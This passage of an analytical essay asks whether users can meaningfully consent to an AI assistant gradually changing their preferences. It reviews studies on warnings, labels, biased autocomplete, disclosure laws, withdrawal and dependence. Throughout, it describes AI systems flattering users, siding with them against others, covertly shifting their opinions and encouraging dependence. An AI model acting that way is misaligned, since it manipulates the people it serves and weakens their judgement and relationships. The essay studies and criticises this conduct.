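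They also point out that the scores alone may not show whether an influence is objectionable. If Bob's case were instead about a patient who dreads exercise and would come to love it, the scores could be identical, but many people would want the system to encourage him. The difference depends partly on how the system changes him and partly on whether he wanted to become that sort of person.

### Permission for a way of changing

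A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they may change. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Other people enjoy a film but wish they didn't. A recommender system that changed either preference might benefit the person, so preventing every change that a system causes would be a mistake.

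People also have preferences about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these "preference-change preferences" and argues that a desirable result doesn't always justify the way someone came to want it. A person might be happy to learn to like mushrooms by eating good ones, but not through subliminal messages.

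Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it should ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content but not about how it will affect them.

Nobody can make such predictions for a year of personal advice. But Joan could have consented to certain methods of influence without knowing how they would change her. In January, she could have told the company that the assistant may give her reasons and point out facts she has missed, but may not flatter her or discourage her from talking to other people. She could also have named changes she hoped for, such as worrying less about work. Rules about method are more useful than hopes about results, because the company can check whether the assistant flatters people even if it can't predict what Joan will value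 in December.

A system could get around a person's meta-preferences by changing them first. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, but Pettigrew observes that the two often change together. Someone who is happily child-free may want to keep preferring that life, then adopt a child and want to keep preferring life with the child. Pettigrew also asks why a preference about preferences should have more authority than an ordinary one. Franklin and colleagues partly agree, since they don't think a weak meta-preference should automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

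Advance permission also raises the question of whether Joan in January may restrict what Joan can choose in December. Pettigrew discusses people who install an app that cuts off their social media after five minutes because they know they will want to stay once they log on. Such a restriction seems harmless when the temptation passes within half an hour. It is much harder to justify when the change is lasting, because the later self would lose options she sincerely wants. By December, Joan might have learned something about her family that gave her good reason to step back.

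A reasonable compromise is to treat Joan's January instructions as a default. The assistant would follow them until she changed them, and would show her the old version when she did. It shouldn't be able to suggest changes, because it could then talk her out of the protection the instructions give her.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* turns meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do. One limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when she looks back from her final state. By itself, this limit has the same flaw as later endorsement. Another limit, "bounded influence", would restrict how much the system can change her before she looks back.

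This is the comparison, mentioned earlier, between the system's policy *π* and a baseline policy *π*₀. If *d* measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the gap at time *t* is:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average *θ*ₜ under *π*, average *θ*ₜ under *π*₀)

The system must then satisfy two conditions:

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

The paper presents δ_max as a cap on each step and *B* as a budget for the total shift, but its formulas don't quite match that description. In the earlier example, Joan's sense of family duty falls by 3 points a month. If it would not have changed under the baseline, a δ_max of 5 would stop the drift in the second month, even though no single month's change exceeds 3. δ_max therefore limits how far she is from the baseline at any time, which protects her against slow drift better than a cap on each step would.

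The total counts the whole gap again every month. Over the year it comes to 3 + 6 + … + 36 = 234, although she has moved only 36 points. A sudden shift of 10 points that lasted all year would total 120. Anyone setting *B* would need to know that the total depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is.

Taking averages before measuring the gap causes a more serious problem. Suppose an assistant amplifies Joan's mood, so that it is equally likely to push her 10 points up or down. Her average position doesn't move, so the gap is zero, even though she is certain to end up 10 points from where she would have been. Sycophancy could have this effect. Measuring the gap for each possible outcome before averaging would detect it.

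*Constructive Alignment* doesn't specify the caps, the measure of distance or the baseline, and it acknowledges that choosing them involves value judgements. If the company sets the caps, it has a reason to make them high. A regulator would be more independent, but would probably have to set the same cap for everyone. Someone leaving an abusive family may want to change far more than Joan does. Letting Joan set her own caps fits the purpose of consent best, but a number such as 5 points would mean little to her. She could more easily say which parts of her life the assistant should leave alone. A regulator could set an outer limit and let users choose a stricter one.

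The choice of scale matters because some changes are more important than others. If Joan's taste for jazz rises by 40 points and her sense of family duty falls by 5, the first change is larger on a simple measure of distance. The measure needs weights, and Joan is the best person to supply them.

The company also can't observe Joan's preferences directly, so it would have to infer them from what she does and says. Asking about them can change them. A monthly questionnaire about her sister, for example, might make her think about the relationship differently. Her answers would also vary somewhat even if nothing had influenced her. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates changes in people's moral judgements that a system should follow, such as those that come from careful thought, from changes it should perhaps ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing why the answers changed, and measuring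 how much they changed doesn't show that.

Finally, the company must subtract the change that would have happened anyway. According to Ashton and Franklin, one earlier proposal for recommender systems defined natural change as the change that would occur if users saw random recommendations. This is easy to calculate, but a random feed is a poor approximation of ordinary life. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison depends on the setting. In education, it might be a human tutor. The paper also warns against using no intervention as the baseline for people whose preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction.

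Comparing Joan with her January self requires no baseline, but it would fail to detect an assistant that stops her from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose assistants learn their values and then pull them back toward those learned values. The pull at each step is α(*M* − *V*), where *V* is the person's current values, *M* is the assistant's picture of them, and α is the strength of the influence. If events had moved Joan from 80 to 60 while the assistant still estimated 80, an α of 0.1 would push her back up by 2 points.

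In a model by Tomašev and colleagues, a strong pull toward an outdated picture can keep people from adapting when circumstances change. The model assumes that this pull exists and that some values suit the circumstances best, so it isn't evidence that real assistants do this. But it does show that keeping someone in place can also be an influence. If the assistant kept Joan at 80 when she would have moved to 60 without it, comparing her with January would show no change, but comparing her with the baseline would show a gap of 20 points.

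A randomised trial could estimate the baseline for a group. Suppose that over a year, family duty fell by 36 points on average among people given the assistant and by 20 among similar people without it. The assistant would account for 16 points of the fall on average. The company could withdraw an update if a trial showed that it moved users too far, but it still couldn't tell Joan how much of her own change came from the assistant.

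## Whether warnings and disclosures are understood and change behaviour

A company that can't tell Joan how its assistant will change her could still warn her that it might. To benefit from the warning, she has to notice it, read it, understand it, believe it and then do something differently. Some people drop out at each stage, so the shares multiply:

share who act on a warning = share who notice it × share of those who read it × share of those who understand it × share of those who believe it × share of those who act

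If 80 percent of the people who reached each stage got through it, about a third would get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Most experiments cover one or two stages, and their participants have usually agreed to pay attention.

### Noticing and reading

Almost nobody reads the terms of an online service. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of the students missed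 this clause.

Skipping the terms is reasonable for a customer who can't change them, but it means that the box Joan ticked in January is almost no evidence of what she knew.

Many people also miss one-line labels, which take much less effort to read. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a German experiment reported in November 2026, some participants read texts with a label naming AI as the source. When the researchers later asked whether there had been a source, 58.5 percent of these participants said no. Of the 159 who remembered one, 135 correctly said it was ChatGPT or an AI. So only about 35 percent of the people with a labelled text (0.415 × 0.849) correctly identified its source. A few of them may have guessed, since 7 percent of people with an unlabelled text also reported a source.

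Forgetting may explain part of this. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested 101 people and found that they were poor at remembering whether an AI or a human had written what they read. People also misremember what they made with AI and what they made without it, according to a study by Tim Zindulka and colleagues that the University of Bayreuth publicised in 2026.

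Memory matters more for Joan than for someone reading a single article. She may notice the company's warning about influence in January, but by June she may have forgotten the advice she got and think she came to her new view of her sister on her own. If so, she can't use the warning to discount the advice.

### Understanding

Clinical trials are a good test of understanding because volunteers have a serious reason to read the form and can usually ask a researcher questions. *Participants' Comprehension of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (Tam et al., 2015) pooled 103 studies. About three-quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw, but only about half understood what a placebo was or that their treatment would be decided by chance. Understanding had not improved over the thirty years.

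People who consent to research seem to best understand simple facts about what they are allowed to do, and to least understand how the study works. A notice about long-term influence would mostly contain the harder kind of information. A user would easily understand that she can cancel her subscription, but she would be less likely to understand how an assistant that agrees with her slightly too often could change her over a year.

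Flory and Emanuel (2004) reviewed attempts to improve understanding among research volunteers and found that the most promising was to have someone spend more time talking one-on-one with each volunteer. That's expensive in a hospital, but an AI assistant could do it with every user. It could ask users to explain the warning in their own words and correct any misunderstandings. However, the company would be using the system to describe its own influence, so an outside body would need to check the conversations.

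Short labels also cause misunderstandings. The Horst Görtz Institute's *AI labels in practice* explains that a label on an image indicates only whether someone used AI to make it, not whether it shows something true. People may still read the label as a comment on accuracy, and those who do will distrust accurate AI content for no good reason. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate and had limited broader effects.

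Joan could misread a familiar notice in a similar way. If the company warns under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes, she will probably think of wrong dates and invented restaurants. She could check every fact it gave her that year, find them all correct, and still have picked up a different attitude to her family from it.

### Believing a label and being persuaded anyway

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Of the participants who got a label, 92.0 percent believed it.

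The messages moved participants' support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Support moved 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). This interval includes a small protective effect: the label could have reduced persuasion by up to 1.73 points, a bit under a fifth of the average effect. Older participants, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

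The label was hardly a warning, though, since calling the author an "expert AI model" may have sounded like a recommendation. The messages also relied on evidence and logic, and Gallegos and colleagues had corrected their factual errors. Someone persuaded by a good argument has no obvious reason to change her mind back when she learns that a machine wrote the argument.

Other research on AI as a source gives mixed results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human sources had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on intentions. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also covers an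 experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Among the 554 participants, the chatbot was more successful with those who thought they were talking to a human, but it also worked on those who knew they weren't.

Knowing that the source is an AI therefore sometimes weakens its influence, usually without removing it. Joan has known since January that her assistant is software, so disclosing it now would not add even this modest protection.

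### Warning people about a bias

A warning that a system is biased seems more useful than a label, because it gives people a reason to be careful. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, the second of which tested such a warning. Participants wrote short essays on contested issues while an AI system suggested ways to continue their sentences that always favoured one side.

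*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which participants wrote about standardised testing. Those who were given autocomplete suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who never accepted a suggestion. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

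In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant's suggestions were biased, and debriefed others straight after the task by telling them what had been done to them and why. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in opinion. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced" and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

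This is stronger evidence against warnings than the experiment on labels, because these people had a specific reason to be wary of the system. Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci offered several possible explanations. People may change their opinions to match what they've written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresh in their minds. If any of these is right, a warning about the AI addresses only part of the problem, because by the end of the essay the arguments are in the person's own words.

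Older research on debriefing found something similar. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them they had done very well or very badly. The researchers then admitted that the scores were invented. The students' opinions of their ability still leaned toward the false scores, probably because they had already thought of reasons why the scores might be right. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how false impressions persist, worked much better. So if a company discovered in December that its assistant had been biased, just telling Joan might do little to undo the bias's effect on her.

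Joan also writes to her assistant every evening. If it drafted a cool reply to her sister and she sent it under her own name, she might come to feel as distant as the message sounded. The essay experiments make that plausible, but the researchers measured opinions only in the short term and had built in the bias on purpose.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had more success with a warning. They asked 2,144 Americans to each discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists without making anything up.

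Before the conversation, some people read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this partisan warning also mentioned the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A control group read no warning.

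In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings cut persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. Both reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning about bias. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34.4 percent of the control group gave it up completely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who got the stronger warning.

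A warning can weaken an AI system's influence, although about three-quarters of the effect remained. In the transcripts, people who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, which may explain how it reduced the effect. There was little sign that they had stopped paying attention.

This may not have been an improvement. ChatGPT was meant to correct mistakes, so the warned participants kept more false beliefs than they would have without the warning. A warning that makes people resist good reasons along with bad ones doesn't help them decide for themselves. Ideally, Joan would still accept the assistant's good advice about her job and discount only its flattery.

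### Warning people about mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task with right answers, which avoided the disagreements about what counts as good advice that can arise in politics or family life. Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue samples. An AI system recommended an answer each time. It was right about most samples but always wrong about one type, in which the cells were split 60 to 40.

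After 60 samples the researchers switched the AI off, and participants did 25 more alone. The table gives the share of mistakes on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants had | Mistakes with AI on | Mistakes after AI went off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | AI, told that 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | AI, told that 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
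| 1 | AI, no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI, general warning about errors and bias | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | AI, no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | No AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that companies should emphasise a system's error rate over its accuracy. Their first experiment only weakly supports this. People told about the 20 percent error rate did better than people told nothing, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. They didn't do significantly better than people told about the 80 percent accuracy rate.

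The general warning roughly halved mistakes in the second experiment. In the third, it made hardly any difference while the AI was on, and warned people made eight times as many mistakes as people who worked alone. After the AI was turned off, the warned group was no longer significantly worse than people who had never had it, while the unwarned group still was. That's encouraging, but it doesn't show that the warned group did better than the unwarned one, because the direct comparison between them wasn't significant. The warning probably helps somewhat, by an amount that varies a lot from one sample of people to the next.

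Ignorance doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because many participants apparently knew that the AI was unreliable and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, people given no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22 percent on average, closer to the true 17 percent than either informed group, but they still made the most mistakes. In the third experiment, about 85 percent of warned participants said they had spotted errors, and the answer to every question was visible on the screen.

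After switching the AI off, the researchers also included a few samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI leaned toward its bias on these samples more than people who hadn't. Neither the general warning in the second experiment nor the accuracy figures in the first significantly reduced this tendency. How much Joan owes her sister is a similar question, because there is nothing she can count to settle it.

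### Nudges that people know about

Researchers have studied a similar question about nudges for longer, because critics objected that nudges work only in secret. A common nudge is the default, the option a person gets if she doesn't choose another.

Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care. The form defaulted to prolonging life for some people and to keeping them comfortable for others. The researchers told people about the default either before they filled in the form or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still affected their choices. Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, found the same with donations to reduce carbon emissions. Telling people that a default might influence them, or what it was for, made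 no significant difference to how well it worked.

People who support nudging welcome this because it suggests that governments can be open about what they're doing. It also seems to undermine the hope that openness would protect people, but these experiments don't show that people couldn't resist. A default is very easy to escape, so someone who knows about it and leaves it in place may be happy with it or may not care enough to tick another box.

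Most of the essay writers, by contrast, denied any influence, so they had no reason to look for a way to undo it. The warning changes nothing for people who don't mind being influenced or for people who can't tell that it's happening. Only the first group has given anything like consent, and the results alone don't show which group a person belongs to.

### Why some warnings work better than others

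A warning probably helps more if it gives the direction of the bias, because a person who knows only that a system is biased doesn't know which way to correct for it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings did better than their general one. But the partisan warnings also named an opponent, and people may have argued back out of hostility to the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison think that claims of partisan bias may matter less on subjects such as career advice.

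Specificity can't fully explain why some warnings work and others fail. The successful warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment was vague, mentioning only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* compares the failed warning about the writing assistant to the reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which is about equally vague.

Those two experiments differ more in whether people could check the AI's output. People who doubted its diagnosis could look at the cells again, but those who doubted a suggested sentence about fracking had nothing on the screen to compare it with. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* reports a similar pattern in research on online searches, where training people to recognise their own biases has had mixed results, but teaching them to check a claim against other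 sources has made them better at judging which sources to trust. The third diagnosis experiment shows that people don't always check, even when it takes only a moment.

For a question about family, checking the assistant's advice mostly means asking someone else. Joan could describe the quarrel to a friend who knows both sisters and see whether the friend gives the same advice. This would be harder if the assistant had also made her less comfortable asking friends for help, which is one of the effects researchers suspect.

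The timing of a warning could matter as well. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci wondering whether people need to see a warning next to the biased suggestions, while they're writing. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* offers a little support for this. Some students used ChatGPT freely, and others used it with a reflection exercise. The students who reflected were less inclined to explain their results in a self-serving way, by 0.21 points on the study's index, but better explanations don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

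*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) found that disclosing a default did little to weaken its effect, while getting people to spell out their own preferences was more effective. Joan could do this by writing down what she thinks about her sister before asking for advice. If the assistant is sycophantic, she should write it somewhere the assistant can't read, because otherwise it might just agree with her.

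Sycophancy is also the bias whose direction a company could most easily state. The company may not know whether users will come to feel that they owe their families more or less, but it can test whether the assistant takes the user's side and warn users if it does. But people may not resist a bias in their own favour. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued back because they thought the system was against them. The Transmitter points out that warnings also failed in a 1997 experiment, in which Fogg and Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. They told some players beforehand that the praise had nothing to do with how they played, but those players still felt better about their performance and the computer than people who got no praise.

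Warnings also have drawbacks. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people trust a model less even when it was fair. If every company prints the same warning whether or not its product needs one, careful companies gain nothing from being careful, and users learn to ignore the warning.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

Current law mostly concerns whether people know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that users know this, unless it's already obvious. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) discusses a related rule that has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public must disclose the AI's role, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone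 takes editorial responsibility for it.

Some American states go further for companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo describes a New York law requiring that users be reminded at least every three hours that the companion is a machine without human feelings. California passed a similar law in October 2025, with narrower rules aimed mainly at minors.

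These laws prevent a real wrong, because a lonely person who believes that someone at the other end cares about her hasn't consented to talking to a machine. Joan didn't make that mistake. The reminder would be true and easy to understand, but it wouldn't affect whether she agreed. In the terms used for medical consent, it isn't material information for her, because she would still have no idea how the conversations might change her.

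Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius argue in a commentary that the reminders may not even help the people they are meant for. Several studies have found that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know that chatbots aren't human, which casts doubt on lawmakers' assumption that repeated reminders will make people less dependent on them.

The two researchers also think reminders could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder might encourage them to reveal more, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment. It might also make people sad to be reminded that their closest companion is artificial. Campos-Castillo worries most about isolated users in crisis, because reminding them that the chatbot exists somewhere they can't reach might increase their risk of suicide.

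Each step in this argument is plausible, but the argument combines findings from different studies, and the researchers present it as a reason to test reminders. It doesn't show that reminders are dangerous on average. They could easily help a teenager who has started to forget that the chatbot is an AI and hurt a grieving widower who hasn't. A trial could compare wordings and intervals, and it would need to measure distress as well as dependence. It seems odd to require a psychological intervention every three hours for many people before anyone has run such a trial.

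A law could instead require companies to disclose effects, for example by publishing what their trials found about attachment or contact with friends, as a drug's leaflet lists its side effects. People would probably read these notices no more carefully than other terms, but journalists, doctors and regulators would read them, and Joan might hear about the results from someone she trusts.

### Whether consent requires the warning to work

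A patient can consent to an anaesthetic after being told that it will make her unconscious, even though knowing this doesn't keep her awake. Joan could also consent to an AI's influence even if a warning doesn't weaken it. If she wants an assistant that can change her mind, a warning that made her impossible to persuade would defeat the purpose. The finding that labels leave persuasion unchanged therefore isn't evidence that people can't consent to being persuaded.

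However, Joan, unlike the patient who agrees to the anaesthetic, might sign up because she expects to resist the influence. She might assume that she can allow for the assistant's bias once she knows about it. Most people probably think this about themselves, and the essay writers' confidence that nothing had influenced them suggests that people are often wrong. If Joan overestimates her resistance, she also underestimates how much she is risking, which on Dougherty's account a person has to know at least roughly in order to consent.

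A company should therefore disclose that its warnings may not protect users, since in some experiments people who knew about a bias were influenced as much as people who didn't. Knowing this wouldn't make Joan any more resistant, but she could limit the influence's effects by keeping her family out of the conversations, turning off the memory, or deciding to talk to a friend before acting on any advice about her sister.

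A user's consent to an AI assistant's influence is doubtful if she has no practical way to act on a warning about it. Suppose the company warned her clearly, and she understood and believed the warning. But she couldn't set the assistant to avoid the subject of her family, she had no way to see how her views had changed, and each change was too small to notice. She would have known that the assistant might change her views, but she couldn't have done anything about it except give up the assistant.

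Faden and Beauchamp hold that a person who authorizes something shares responsibility for the outcome. This is fair when she could have used what she knew. But if the company's own tests showed that warned users changed as much as unwarned ones, and it gave Joan no way to limit the influence, it couldn't fairly answer her complaint in December by saying it had warned her.

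## Free choice and withdrawal when use changes the user

After a year, Joan may no longer want to cancel her subscription, and the assistant may be one of the reasons. That would weaken what the company could call her final protection, that she can always cancel if she dislikes what the assistant is doing to her.

### What withdrawing can and can't undo

Joan gave her permission in January, when she knew least about the assistant. If she couldn't withdraw it, that decision would bind her for as long as the influence lasted. A right to withdraw also makes it more reasonable for her to accept unknown effects, because she can stop once she sees what they are.

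Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, points out that participants in nearly all research studies can revoke their consent at any time, whereas in unregulated consumer apps a meaningful opt-out is "virtually non-existent". Kane is mostly concerned with personal data, which a user may be unable to control once companies have collected it, even if cancelling the app takes a minute.

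The GDPR requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make their earlier use of the data unlawful. Consent to influence could sensibly work the same way. Once Joan withdraws, the company would have to stop advising her, stop using what it has stored about her and stop sending messages that invite her back. It wouldn't have wronged her by giving earlier advice that she had validly agreed to.

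Stopping the exposure doesn't restore Joan's earlier beliefs or attachments. Even if the company deletes its notes about the quarrel, she will still think she owes her family less. She may miss the assistant, as users seemed to miss Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots when they were about to lose access. Her sister may also have got used to not hearing from her.

Deleting everything could even make it harder for Joan to recover. The old conversations are the best evidence of how she came to her new view, and a friend who read them might spot where the assistant took her side too readily. The company should therefore let her download them before it erases its copy. It could also let her stop in stages, as patients do with some antidepressants, by first turning off the memory and the family advice.

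### How use changes the wish to continue

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to an AI makes people want to talk to one again. They surveyed people about their beliefs, then ran two experiments. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. Most chose the AI, and those who did thought it much less likely to judge them.

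The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with an AI or a human, regardless of which the person had asked for. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. Human listeners got the same instructions as the AI, to be supportive and empathetic. After exclusions, 944 people who had shared an experience remained.

Among people who had asked for an AI, those who got one were 1.22 points more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a human. They also enjoyed the conversation more and found it more empathetic. People who had asked for a human but got an AI were about half a point more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they didn't find the AI significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. When the transcripts were scored with a language model, the AI's replies were rated equally empathetic whether or not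 people had asked for an AI, so the difference in how empathetic they seemed probably came from how people perceived them.

Shi and colleagues then asked whom participants would choose next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 percent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human, which makes the odds of choosing an AI about 2.8 times as high. Among people who had originally wanted a human, those odds were roughly three times as high if they had just talked to an AI.

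This looks like strong evidence that chatbots draw people away from human company, but the starting figures complicate it.

| Partner they were given | Wanted an AI beforehand | Wanted an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap came from people who had talked to a human. They had found the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than they expected, and many now preferred a human. Everyone had a conversation, so the experiments can't show how many people would have changed their answers without one. The results suggest that an evening with a friend might increase Joan's wish for human company at least as much as an evening with the assistant reduces it.

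The longer study by Shi and colleagues, done with OpenAI, uses the four-week trial Fang and colleagues reported earlier. At the start and after 28 days, the trial's 981 participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both an AI and a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Both shifts were small (0.12 standard deviations) and depended on the topic the researchers assigned.

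| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for initial preferences, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95 percent confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38), and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group (1.55 to 3.25). The paper's summary states that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. That matches the groups' averages only if "personal" includes the open-ended group, in which under 10 percent of conversations were about emotional support. The odds of choosing a human were significantly lower than in the non-personal group only among people assigned personal topics (odds ratio 0.56, 0.38 to 0.83).

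The topics were assigned at random, so they probably caused the difference. But the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. Participants also only reported what they would choose, and nobody checked whom they actually turned to. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of topic on how much people socialised, so a month of personal conversations seems to change people's stated preferences before it visibly changes their behaviour.

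### Why people return to a system that flatters them

People whose chatbots more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI at the end of the trial. But Shi and colleagues didn't assign the amount of validation, so people who already like confiding in an AI may invite more of it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested flattery more directly. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge whether the writer of each post behaved badly. The members had judged against the writer every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the posts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

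The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table gives the difference flattery made, in points on seven-point scales.

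| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People who discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again than people who used the other version. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair". Each person in these experiments tried only one version, so the ratings being compared come from different people. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try several systems and choose one, a small majority picked the sycophantic one.

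Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), objects to Cheng and colleagues' comparisons. In one experiment, they instructed the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", but few people have a friend who would judge them that way. The 49 percent figure compares the models with Reddit users and advice columnists, who don't know the person asking. A spouse or close friend might flatter that person more than any chatbot. Tappin argues that to find out whether chatbots harm people, researchers must compare using them with what people would have done otherwise.

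This is a good objection to the claim that Joan would have been better off without an assistant. If she would otherwise have called a friend who always thinks her sister is impossible, the assistant may have made no difference. But comparing two versions of a chatbot, as the experiments do, is a good way to test whether a company's design choices affect how much people want to come back.

Even then, part of the 13 percent could reflect a dislike of being scolded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and say people often took neutral replies as agreement. A fairer test would compare flattery with tactful honesty, which Joan would presumably want from a friend.

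### Learning from experience, or losing the choice

Wanting more of something after trying it is usually a result of learning. Someone who expects to hate the gym and finds after a month that she enjoys it hasn't become less free. Much of what Shi and colleagues found could also be learning. People rated the AI's emotional support over a point higher after the conversation than before, and they may have discovered that it was better than they expected.

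The preference is more suspect if it grows for reasons unrelated to how well the assistant serves the user. The users whom Kirk and colleagues classed as showing signs of dependency wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, so they weren't learning that it was good. Sycophancy causes a subtler problem, because the assistant's agreement may lead Joan to judge its advice good and return for more. She can't check advice about her sister as easily as a gym member can check whether she is getting fitter.

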